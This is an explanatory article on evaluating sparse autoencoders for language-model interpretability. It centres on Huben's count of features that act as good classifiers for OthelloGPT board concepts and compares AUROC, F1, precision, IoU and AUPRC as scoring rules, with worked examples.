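# Counting good classifiers: a measure of sparse autoencoder feature quality and its limits

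## Sparse autoencoders and classifier scores

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that reconstructs the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, from a few parts at a time, called *features*. One feature may be active for Arabic script, another for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, use SAEs because people can often understand the features when they can't understand the raw activity.

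One way to judge a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is to try every feature as a yes/no test for each concept on a list, then count the concepts that have at least one good test. The first such count used a small model of the board game Othello, where code can supply the right answer for every square.

### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In a small model this list may have 512 numbers, so each token corresponds to a point in a 512-dimensional space.

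Interpreting the list one number at a time works badly. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Many researchers therefore look for meaning in directions, which are weighted mixtures of all the numbers. The idea goes back to early work that gave each word a vector. Olah recalls in *What is a Linear Representation?* that King − Man + Woman gave Queen in that work. On this view, a French text pushes the activations some distance along a "French" direction, whatever else the text is about.

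A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more concepts than they have dimensions. The concepts then interfere with each other slightly, which does little harm as long as few are present at once. If this is right, any activation vector is roughly a sum of a few directions from a large set, and the task is to find that set. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) start from the ideas that concepts are represented as directions and that networks use superposition, and they describe both as hypotheses.

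### What an SAE computes

Let $x$ be the activation vector for one token. The SAE has $m$ features, usually many more than $x$ has entries. The *encoder* gives each feature its own set of weights $w_i$, multiplies $x$ by them and adds a constant $b_i$. A step called ReLU then replaces every negative result with zero. What remains is the feature's activation, $f_i(x)$, and for most features on most tokens it is zero. The *decoder* gives each feature a direction $d_i$ in the original space, multiplies that direction by the feature's activation, and adds everything up together with a constant vector $c$:

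$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Suppose only three features are active on some token, at strengths 4, 2 and 0.5. The rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ is then $c + 4d_1 + 2d_2 + 0.5d_3$, and a person who knows what those three features stand for has a short description of what the model represented at that token.

Nobody chooses the weights by hand, and nobody supplies labels. Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small, on average over a large number of tokens:

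$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation. The researcher picks $\lambda$, which sets the trade-off between the two. Training could lower the penalty without making anything sparser by shrinking all the activations and lengthening all the directions to match. To prevent this, researchers usually hold every $d_i$ at length 1.

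The penalty also shrinks activations that should stay large. Partly for this reason, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, dropped it and instead kept the $k$ largest activations on each token, setting the rest to zero. Many other variants use the same basic encoder and decoder but differ mostly in how they enforce sparsity.

SAEs can be very large. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to about 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. Fewer than 300 of those features were active on an average token, and roughly 65% never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

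### L0, unexplained variance and loss recovered

Researchers can compute three numbers for any SAE without labelling anything. *L0* is the average number of features active on an input, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. *Unexplained variance* is the reconstruction error as a share of the error from always guessing the average activation vector $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{unexplained variance} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

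Zero is perfect, and 1 is no better than the average. Many papers report one minus this figure and call it explained variance.

*Loss recovered* concerns the language model's behaviour. The tester puts the rebuilt activations back into the model in place of the real ones and measures how well it still predicts the next token. If $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H_{\text{SAE}}$ its loss with rebuilt activations, and $H_0$ its loss with all those activations set to zero, then

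$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_{\text{SAE}} - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

If a model's loss is 3.0 normally, 3.2 with the SAE's rebuilt activations and 10.0 with the activations set to zero, the score is (10.0 − 3.2)/(10.0 − 3.0), or 97%. This overstates the SAE's quality, because setting activations to zero damages the model so much that even a poor SAE looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues' SAE with 16 million features scored 98.2% on GPT-4, but with the rebuilt activations GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

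An SAE can do well on all three even if its features are meaningless. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that having one meaning is a property of an individual feature, while measures such as reconstruction error describe the whole set. The features can add up to an accurate reconstruction even if none of them makes sense individually.

Gao and colleagues imagine an extreme case, an SAE with unlimited features and only one active at a time. It could assign a separate feature to every activation vector it receives. L0 would then be 1 and unexplained variance would be 0, but the SAE would be a lookup table and would explain nothing.

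Real SAEs are nowhere near that limit, which leaves open whether the worry matters in practice. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each data point from about 20 of them, with some directions much more common than others. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with exactly 3,200 features. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%.

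Reconstruction is still a useful measure. Templeton and colleagues found that SAEs with a low training loss tended to have interpretable features, though they call the loss only a proxy for what they care about. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, treat a good balance of sparsity and reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient. That seems about right, because an SAE that reconstructs very little of the activations has surely missed things, but good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that it has found the features a person would want.

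### Labelled concepts in place of true features

The ideal check would compare an SAE's features with the model's "true features", the directions the model uses. Nobody has a list of these for a language model, because the concepts arise in training. Researchers use SAEs to find out what they are. Templeton and colleagues could not estimate how many features Claude 3 Sonnet has, and thought it quite likely that the millions they found were too few by orders of magnitude. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, gives the lack of known true features as the reason the field relies on indirect measures. Artificial data like Korznikov's do come with a complete list, because the experimenters define the features.

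Testers therefore supply their own list of *concepts*, meaning properties of the input that somebody can label true or false. Gao and colleagues collected 61 yes/no datasets for properties they expected a good SAE to pick up, such as the language of a text or its sentiment. Bricken and colleagues needed no human labels for Arabic script, since Arabic characters occupy known blocks of Unicode. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used models trained on chess and Othello games, where a program can replay the moves and label properties of the board, such as whether there is a knight on f3 in chess.

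A test with labelled concepts measures whether the SAE has features for concepts the testers thought of, and the testers are guessing that the model represents those concepts at all. Gao and colleagues concede that their version rests on strong assumptions about which features are natural. The guess is safer for the board games, because a model can hardly predict legal moves without keeping some track of the board.

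### Turning an activation into a yes or no

A feature's activation is a number and a label is true or false, so to compare them the tester picks a *firing threshold* and counts any activation above it as a "yes". In the board-game work, the threshold was a fraction of the feature's highest activation. The researchers tried fractions from 0, where any activation above zero counts as a "yes", to 0.9 in steps of 0.1.

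In an invented example, 20 of 100 texts are in French, so the *base rate* of the concept "this text is in French" is 20%. With the firing threshold set at zero, a feature fires on a text if its highest activation anywhere in that text is above zero. One feature fires on 25 texts, 15 of which are French.

| | Feature fires | Feature stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 15 | 5 | 20 |
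| Not French | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

*Precision* is the share of firings that are correct: 15 out of 25, or 0.60. *Recall* is the share of French texts that the feature catches: 15 out of 20, or 0.75. The *F1 score* combines the two as their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

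The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. A feature with perfect precision that activates on only a tenth of the French texts has an F1 of 0.18, whereas the ordinary average of its precision and recall is 0.55. The 70 texts on which the feature is correctly inactive do not affect precision, recall or F1.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) uses the activations directly, without a firing threshold. It is the probability that a random French text has a higher activation than a random non-French text, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

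The 100 texts make 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. In 15 × 70 = 1,050 of them, only the French text fires the feature, so it wins. In 5 × 10 = 50, only the other text does, so the French text loses. Neither text fires the feature in 5 × 70 = 350 pairs, and these ties count as half a win each, or 175 wins. Both texts fire it in the remaining 15 × 10 = 150 pairs, where the winner depends on how strongly each text does so, which the table doesn't show. If the French text wins 130 of these, the AUROC is (1,050 + 175 + 130) / 1,600, or about 0.85.

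The same feature gets 0.67 by one score and 0.85 by the other, so the choice of score affects any count of good classifiers.

Real features show the same gap between precision and recall. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens in the study by Bricken and colleagues, but 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic feature fires. That 81% is the feature's precision at a threshold of zero. Only 25% of the tokens are Arabic among its weakest activations, compared with 98% above an activation of 5, so a higher threshold would raise precision but lower recall. Recall was already imperfect, since in a handful of random examples the feature missed the prefix "al-", the Arabic "the", five times. A different Arabic feature fired in those places.

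### The linear probe as a yardstick

When no feature scores well on a concept, the SAE may have missed it, or the model may never have represented it. A *linear probe* helps to tell these apart. It is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the model's activations $x$, adds a constant and classifies the example as positive if the result is high enough. Unlike an SAE, it learns from labelled examples, such as ones marked French or not French. The researcher then scores it on examples held back from training.

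If the probe does well, the information is in the activations and lies along a direction. Karvonen and colleagues found this for their board-game models, where probes for which piece is on which square reached an average F1 of 0.98 in chess and 0.99 in Othello. An SAE without good features for the squares of those boards has therefore failed to capture information that is in the model's activations.

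Before the ReLU step, a feature's activation has the same form as a probe's output: a weighted sum of $x$ plus a constant. Every feature in a standard SAE is therefore in effect a probe whose weights were learned without labels. A probe fitted to the labels shows roughly how well any single feature could do, but matching it is hard for a feature trained only to help reconstruct activations.

Templeton and colleagues note that probes may need a new labelled dataset for each concept. Once trained, an SAE provides millions of features without further training or labelled data, including some for concepts that nobody thought to label.

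## How the good classifiers are counted

The Othello count comes from a research report that Robert Huben published on his blog, *From AI to ZI*, in March 2024. Huben used a model called OthelloGPT because he could list concepts before training any SAE and had good evidence that the model represented them.

### OthelloGPT and its 192 concepts

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. The game starts with four discs on the centre squares. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can flip discs on the far side of the board.

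Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an 8-layer language model on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each token stands for the square of one move, and there are 60 tokens because nobody plays on the four centre squares. The training data contain no boards or rules, yet the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. It can't have done this by memorising games, because when they removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate rose only to 0.02%.

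Li and colleagues then looked for the board state in the model's activations. Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty had error rates above 20%. Non-linear probes got the error below 2%, so the activations did contain the board state, but it didn't seem to lie along simple directions.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the probes had been trained to detect the wrong concepts, because the activations represent whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, not whether it is black or white. Black discs are "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a probe for "black" has to combine the disc's owner with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum can't do. Changing the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty" raised the accuracy of linear probes from about 75% to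 as much as 99.6%.

The model also uses these directions. Nanda and colleagues changed the owner of a disc by pushing the activations along the "mine" or "yours" direction, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 when the activations were unchanged. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) later removed the probe directions from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, the rate expected from guessing among three answers. The activations apparently contain no second linear representation of the board for an SAE to find.

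Each of the board's 64 squares can be in one of three states, which Huben calls empty, own and enemy. This gives 192 concepts, such as "this corner is empty" or "the enemy has a disc on this square". Exactly 64 of them are true at any moment, one for each square. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, still score SAEs against the same 192 concepts.

### Probes first

Huben trained his own OthelloGPT with the same architecture as the original (25 million parameters and 512 activations per token), but on 640,000 games instead of 20 million. About 5% of its predicted moves were illegal, 500 times the original's error rate. Huben attributed this to the shorter training and decided to use the model as long as he could still recover the board from its activations with linear probes.

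He trained one probe per square on the activations at layer 6, using 100,000 labelled games and leaving out the first and last few turns of each. The probes gave the wrong state 10% of the time, which is far better than chance but much worse than the best comparable result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) reports an error rate of 0.5% on a better-trained OthelloGPT.

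Each probe gives three scores for its square, one per state, and picks the highest. To compare a probe with a single SAE feature, Huben needed one number per concept. If $a$ is the probe's score for the state in question, and $b$ and $c$ are its scores for the other two, he used

$$s = a - \tfrac{1}{2}(b + c)$$

A square with scores of 5 for own, 1 for enemy and 0 for empty gets 4.5 on the concept "own" and −3 on "empty". Only the differences between the scores matter, because adding the same amount to all three doesn't change the probe's answer.

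Huben then computed an AUROC for each of the 192 concepts, and it was above 0.9 for 180 of them. Based on this result, he set the cut-off for a good classifier at 0.9, a choice he called semi-arbitrary. He used 180 as the denominator because it would be unfair to blame an SAE for missing concepts that a probe trained with labels couldn't find either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also treats checking what the model represents as necessary before interpreting a low score.

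The twelve failures all concern the four centre squares. Those squares are never empty, so four of the twelve concepts have no true cases and therefore no AUROC. The other eight, about who owns the centre discs, are harder to explain. Huben suggests that the model may treat squares that start out filled differently. But Nanda and colleagues' study found 99.6% accuracy averaged over the whole board, so the error rate on the centre squares could be at most about 6%. The problem therefore probably lies in Huben's model or his probes, and with the original OthelloGPT the denominator might well have been 188.

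### Scoring every feature against every concept

The SAE had 1,024 features, twice the number of activations. Its encoder and decoder shared their weights, so $w_i = d_i$ for every feature, and the decoder had no constant vector. Huben trained it on 100,000 games at layer 6. He tried a range of sparsity penalties and picked the one with the lowest sum of unexplained variance and share of features active. He made that choice without using the labelled concepts, so he did not tune this SAE to get a high count.

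On test games, an average token activated about 122 features, or 12% of the total, and the SAE left 17% of the variance unexplained. An L0 of 122 is not very sparse, but Huben defended it by arguing that even an SAE with a perfect feature for each concept would need 64 active features to describe the board, plus others for whatever else the model represents. He did not measure loss recovered, so we don't know how well the model would have played with the reconstructed activations.

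The count itself is simple. Every feature gets an AUROC for every concept, which for 1,024 features and 192 concepts means almost 200,000 scores. If $G$ is the set of 180 concepts that passed the probe test, the number of good classifiers is the number of concepts in $G$ whose best feature passes the cut-off:

$$N = \left|\left\{\, g \in G : \max_{i}\ \mathrm{AUROC}(f_i, g) > 0.9 \,\right\}\right|$$

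AUROC needs no firing threshold, so there is nothing else to choose. The name "good classifiers" comes from Andrew Quaisley, who later used the same count to compare ways of training SAEs.

Huben's SAE scored 9 out of 180. It had good classifiers for 9 of the 60 concepts about whether a square is empty, and for none of the 120 about who owns a disc. The best feature for ownership reached an AUROC of 0.86, on a corner square, and the best one away from the corners reached 0.83. Karvonen and colleagues left empty squares off the list of concepts in their own Othello tests later that year, and Huben's SAE would have scored zero on that list with Huben's cut-off.

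"Empty" is an easy concept. A filled square never becomes empty again, so the model only has to check whether the token for that square has appeared in the game. Nanda and colleagues found that probes could tell empty squares from filled ones with 98.9% accuracy partway through the model's first layer. Corners are fairly easy too. No square lies beyond a corner, so nobody can trap a disc there, and it keeps its color for the rest of the game. For any other square, the model has to compute which discs each later move flipped.

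(Huben also tried scoring features as tests for legal moves, but a legal move always lands on an empty square, and several apparent successes turned out to be tests for "empty".)

### Ten random seeds

A single SAE's result might have been bad luck, so Huben trained the SAE ten times on the same games with different random seeds, which changed only the starting weights and the order of the training data. He then recorded which squares had a good classifier in each run.

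Across runs, good classifiers clustered on the ring of twelve squares around the centre and on the corners. The corners were the only squares where any feature passed 0.9 for own or enemy. The first SAE had no such feature, so a count from one run can miss concepts that another run finds. But the general pattern was stable, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the low count.

Huben guesses, but did not test, that the squares around the centre are more prominent, either in the games or in the activations. All four opening moves land there, and they affect which other moves become legal.

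### Comparing directions

Huben also compared the features with the probes without using any games. For each of the 192 probe directions, he found the SAE feature with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The closest features were fairly near the probe directions but did not match them. He considered a similarity of about 0.6 enough for an almost perfect classifier.

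That is high for a space this large. Cao and colleagues put the typical size of the cosine between two random directions in 512 dimensions at about 0.035, and even the closest match among 1,024 random directions would usually have a cosine of only about 0.15. So the SAE had learned something related to the board.

However, a feature whose direction is similar to a probe's isn't always a good classifier. Huben found some with a poor AUROC, including one that seemed to respond to a row of white discs. A feature's direction also leaves out its constant $b_i$ and the ReLU step, which together can set the activation to zero on many of the true cases. Scoring the activations takes all of this into account, which is a good reason to base the count on them.

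### From 9 to 33

Readers of the report suggested two changes. One was to try earlier layers, because a commenter who had been training SAEs on the original OthelloGPT had also found few features for single squares in the later layers, but more in the middle ones. The other was to use separate weights for the encoder and decoder and add a constant to the decoder. Joseph Bloom, an interpretability researcher, suspected that sharing the weights and leaving out the constant had made the SAE worse.

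Huben first tried earlier layers, and layers 2 and 3 did best, with up to 30 good classifiers at layer 3. Giving the encoder and decoder separate weights then helped a little more, mainly in layers 2 to 4, and Huben revised his headline figure from 9 to 33 out of 180. The extra features were spread unevenly across the board. The ring of 20 squares between the edge and the ring around the centre accounts for 60 of the 180 concepts, but the layer-3 SAE with shared weights had a good classifier for only one of them, and separate weights did not fix this.

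Most of the improvement came from changing the layer, which probe accuracy would not have predicted. Probes get more accurate with depth. In the original model, Nanda and colleagues' probes improved from 90.9% in the first layer to 99.6% near the end. Choosing a layer by probe accuracy therefore leads to a late one, like layer 6, which Huben first used on Nanda's recommendation. But when Hazineh and colleagues edited the model's representation of the board, edits in the middle layers changed its moves the most, and edits in the last two had no effect. SAEs may find single squares more easily in layers where the model is still using them, though nobody has shown that this explains the difference in counts.

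The count of 33 is the best result from several layers and two designs, so it is slightly inflated in a way the original 9 was not. It is still less than a fifth of the number found with probes.

### Was the model to blame?

Huben's OthelloGPT was much worse at Othello than the original, and a poorly trained model might represent the board too messily for an SAE. Another group reported in the comments that they had already trained SAEs on layer 6 of the original model, with various numbers of features and sparsity penalties, and had found extremely similar results. They gave no counts, and after reading Huben's report they saw no need to write up their own work, so this is weak replication. But it was independent, used the better model, and agrees with what the other commenter saw in the later layers, so the 5% error rate is probably not the main cause.

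A more serious worry is that the SAE may not have been trained enough. It left 17% of the variance unexplained, and longer training had clearly improved the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. One commenter thought the SAE was substantially undertrained and suggested using ten to a hundred times as much data.

Bloom also pointed to a study that is easily compatible with Huben's result, though it sounds contradictory. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a smaller Othello model and reported finding *all* the types of feature that earlier probes had found. This is a much weaker target than Huben's, because one feature for an enemy disc on one square is enough to show that the type exists, whereas Huben's count requires one for every square. He, Ge and colleagues also trained on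 the separate outputs of the model's components instead of the running total that Huben used.

### What Huben concluded

Huben's first version stated in bold that SAEs, as researchers then trained them, may miss most of the interesting, human-understandable features in a language model. Bloom thought this went too far. He argued that nobody understood OthelloGPT well enough to say that the SAE had failed. It had only failed to produce what Huben expected, and the model might work with other concepts. Huben replied that he had meant to stress the word "may" and was offering a single demonstration. Two days after publication, he reworded the bold claims and added the new figure of 33. He also said he hoped nobody would take the report as a reason to give up on SAEs.

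The remaining claim is narrower and easier to defend. An SAE can have many features that people understand and still lack features for most of a set of understandable concepts that the model represents. One example is enough to show that this can happen, but not how often it happens or whether a better-trained SAE would have the same problem.

### The procedure for any set of concepts

Nothing in the method depends on Othello except the source of the labels. For another model and another list of concepts, it goes as follows:

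1. Write down the concepts before looking at the SAE's features, and label each one true or false on a large set of inputs.
2. Train a linear probe for each concept on the same activations that the SAE reconstructs, and score the probe on inputs held back from training.
3. Choose a score and a cut-off, and drop every concept whose probe falls short. The number of concepts left is the denominator.
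4. Run the SAE on held-back inputs, record the activation of every feature, and score every feature against every remaining concept.
5. Keep the best score for each concept and count the concepts whose best score passes the cut-off. A concept counts once even if ten features pass, and one feature can serve for several concepts.
6. Repeat the count with other random seeds and at other layers, and report it together with the denominator, L0 and unexplained variance.

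## Choosing the score and the cut-off

Huben's count of 33 out of 180 depends on the choice of AUROC as the score and 0.9 as the cut-off. Other researchers have chosen differently, and a feature that easily passes one rule can fail another badly.

### The cut-offs in use

Huben based the 0.9 cut-off on the probes' scores and called it semi-arbitrary. Karvonen and colleagues looked for features with at least 95% precision in their chess and Othello models, and Karvonen called that figure arbitrary.

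Simon and Zou (2024) used F1 in *InterPLM*. They trained SAEs on a protein language model, whose tokens are amino acids, and took 433 concepts, such as binding sites, from the protein database Swiss-Prot. A feature counted if its F1 was above 0.5 for at least one concept. They give no reason for 0.5 where they define the measure, and it is fairly lenient, since a feature with precision and recall both at 0.51 passes. Three of their features match the barrel-shaped part of one family of proteins, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. The first is specific to that family, but the other two also fire on similar barrels elsewhere. A cut-off of 0.5 admits all three, 0.7 admits two and 0.9 admits one.

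Simon and Zou also count features, while Huben counts concepts. They found up to 2,548 passing features in a layer, but these cover at most 143 concepts, so 143 is the number to compare with Huben's 33.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues made this kind of count before SAEs existed. In *Network Dissection* (2017), they tested every unit of an image classifier as a detector for each of more than a thousand visual concepts. They compared the part of the image where the unit was most active with the part that people had labelled. Their score was intersection over union (IoU), the area in both parts divided by the area in either. For the invented French feature with 15 correct firings, 10 false ones and 5 misses, the IoU would be 15/30, or 0.5. A unit counted as a detector if its IoU was above 0.04.

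*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises this cut-off as surprisingly low and unexplained, and points out that even the best example units reach an IoU of only 30%. IoU does run lower than F1 for the same feature. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the conversion:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{IoU}}{1 + \text{IoU}}$$

So 0.04 corresponds to an F1 of about 0.08, and 30% to 0.46, which would still fail the cut-off for proteins.

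Part of the explanation is probably the firing threshold. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as "on" only in the top 0.5% of its activations. Suppose a concept covers 5% of the image area. A unit that is on in 0.5% of the area can overlap with at most a tenth of the concept, so its IoU can't exceed 0.1 even if every firing is correct. For a concept that covers more than 12.5% of the area, no unit could pass at all. (This assumes that the unit fires about equally often in the images used for scoring.)

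Bau and colleagues defend their cut-off by saying that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but leave the order of the networks stable. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021), which applies the same cut-off to chest X-rays, also focuses on comparing models. This defence is fair for rankings, but it doesn't support a claim like Huben's, that an SAE lacks features for most of the concepts that probes can find, because that claim depends on the count itself being meaningful.

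### Common and rare concepts

Suppose a feature fires on 90% of the inputs where a concept is true and on 5% of those where it is false, always with the same strength. Given a random pair of one positive and one negative input, the probability that the feature fires on only the positive one is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The probability that it fires on both or neither is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14. These are ties, which count half, so the AUROC is 0.855 + 0.07 = 0.925.

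The base rate appears nowhere in this calculation. Precision and F1 depend on it heavily, as a test on 10,000 inputs shows:

| Base rate | Correct firings | False firings | Precision | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.925 |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.925 |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.925 |

If the concept is true of 1% of inputs, more than five in six of the feature's firings are false alarms, yet the feature still counts as a good classifier at an AUROC cut-off of 0.9. Its F1 score falls below 0.5 when the concept is true of less than about 3% of inputs.

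This isn't much of a problem for Othello, where a third of Huben's 192 concepts are true at any moment. At a base rate of one third, the feature's precision and F1 are both 0.90. The problem is larger for text, where concepts can be much rarer. At the 0.13% base rate of Arabic script in the study by Bricken and colleagues, the same feature would have a precision of about 2%.

AUROC still has an advantage over precision, because it doesn't change with the mix of texts. A tester who collects equal numbers of French and non-French texts has set the base rate at 50%, so the resulting precision is a poor guide to how the feature behaves on ordinary text. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses AUROC for 113 classification tasks because it doesn't require a classification threshold. But someone who sees a feature fire and wants to know what that means needs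 precision at the base rate of the text in question.

A third option is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The tester lowers the firing threshold step by step from the highest activation, works out precision $P_n$ and recall $R_n$ at each step, and averages the precision over the gains in recall:

$$\text{AUPRC} = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

The example feature's precision-recall curve has only two steps, because all its firings are equally strong. At a base rate of 1%, its AUPRC is 0.9 × 0.154 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.14. At 50%, it is about 0.90.

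*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports AUPRC for image classes, where each class has far fewer positives than negatives, but keeps AUROC for language tasks. The average AUPRC for single features ranged from 0.24 to 0.52, depending on the image model and the type of SAE. These figures are hard to turn into a count because a feature that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the concept's base rate. A cut-off of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance for a concept that is true half the time, but fifty times chance for one that is true 1% of the time. A count based on AUPRC would need a separate cut-off for each concept, perhaps a fraction of the probe's AUPRC.

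### Which scores pass a sanity check?

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores in two ways on neurons and linear probes from vision and language models, each paired with a concept that describes it well. In the first test, they randomly deleted half of the concept's positive labels, which is like describing a "cat" neuron as a "black cat" neuron. In the second, they added random positive labels until there were twice as many, which is like describing it as an "animal" neuron. Both changes make the description worse, so a sensible score should fall. A score passed if it fell noticeably for more than 90% of the neurons in both tests, and it also had to do so for simulated neurons that matched their concept perfectly.

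Their names for the scores need some care. They treat the neuron's activity as the truth and the concept as the prediction, so their "recall" is the feature's precision as a classifier, and their "inverse AUC" is its AUROC. With the names turned round to fit a count of good classifiers, the results on real neurons were:

| Score | Fell after removing labels | Fell after adding labels |
|---|---|---|
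| Precision | 98.7% | 0% |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| AUROC | 52.8% | 99.99% |
| AUPRC | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

F1, IoU and correlation passed. AUPRC was borderline, because it narrowly failed on simulated neurons when the concept was true exactly half the time. AUROC failed, again because of rare concepts. For example, if 1% of images show cats and half of those cats are black, a perfect cat feature used as a classifier for "black cat" is wrong half the time it fires. Its precision is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67, but its AUROC is 0.997 because the other cats are such a small share of the negatives.

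One broad feature can therefore count as a "good classifier" for many narrower concepts. For example, Huben found that features for "empty" looked like classifiers for legal moves.

The other test by Oikarinen and colleagues also supports F1 over AUROC, but it does not support AUPRC. They took neurons with a known function, scored each against the right concept and many wrong ones, and checked how well each metric ranked the right pairs above the wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation got 0.88, F1 0.81, AUROC 0.76 and AUPRC 0.69. Correlation here is the ordinary correlation between the activation and a label of 0 or 1, and it seems underused for SAEs. The test used neurons rather than SAE features, but SAE features tend to fire rarely, which is where AUROC did worst.

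### Features that cover part of a concept

AUROC can also score a useful feature too low. A feature that fires on a fifth of the positives and never on a negative has a precision of 1. The positive scores higher in a fifth of the positive-negative pairs and the rest are ties, which count half, so the AUROC is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, not far above guessing. Five such features, each covering a different fifth, would together identify the concept perfectly, but none would count, because a feature that never fires wrongly has to catch 80% of the positives to reach 0.9.

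In an extreme example from Simon and Zou, one feature fires on two particular positions in an enzyme domain (a functional section of a protein) that is hundreds of amino acids long. It was right every time on the 45 such enzymes in the test data, but its recall was only 0.011 because it missed all the other amino acids in each domain. Simon and Zou therefore redefined recall as the share of *domains* in which the feature fires at least once, which raised this feature's recall to 1.0. The change makes sense for a biologist who wants to know whether a protein contains the domain. It also makes a high F1 much easier to reach, since a single correct firing now counts as detecting the entire domain. All the F1 scores in their count use this definition.

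With the ordinary definition of recall, the four cut-offs disagree about nearly every example so far:

| Feature | AUROC > 0.9 | Precision ≥ 0.95 | F1 > 0.5 | IoU > 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of positives, 5% of negatives, base rate 10% | pass (0.93) | fail (0.67) | pass (0.77) | pass (0.62) |
| The same, base rate 1% | pass (0.93) | fail (0.15) | fail (0.26) | pass (0.15) |
| A fifth of positives, no negatives | fail (0.60) | pass (1.00) | fail (0.33) | pass (0.20) |
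| The enzyme feature | fail (0.51) | pass (1.00) | fail (0.02) | fail (0.01) |

Precision is the right choice for someone who wants to trust that the concept is present when a feature fires and doesn't mind needing several features per concept, which is why Karvonen and colleagues built a separate measure on it. Used alone, precision would count a feature as a good classifier even if it fired only once in the test set and happened to be right. F1 is suited to testing whether one feature represents the concept, and based on the sanity checks, it is a better default than AUROC when concepts are rare.

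### The firing threshold

F1, unlike AUROC, requires the tester to decide when a feature is on. The simplest rule is to count any activation above zero. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data, uses this rule, as does *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026), which scores SAEs for image models against labelled birds and everyday objects. Zero is a natural cut-off for an SAE because most activations are exactly zero. But it gives the weakest firings the same weight as the strongest, and weak firings are often wrong, as they were for the Arabic feature.

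Klotz and colleagues deliberately ignore how strongly a feature activates. If a feature means one thing when weakly active and another when strongly active, they want it to score badly, because it has failed to separate two concepts. This is reasonable, but a feature with some weak background noise gets the same penalty as one with two meanings.

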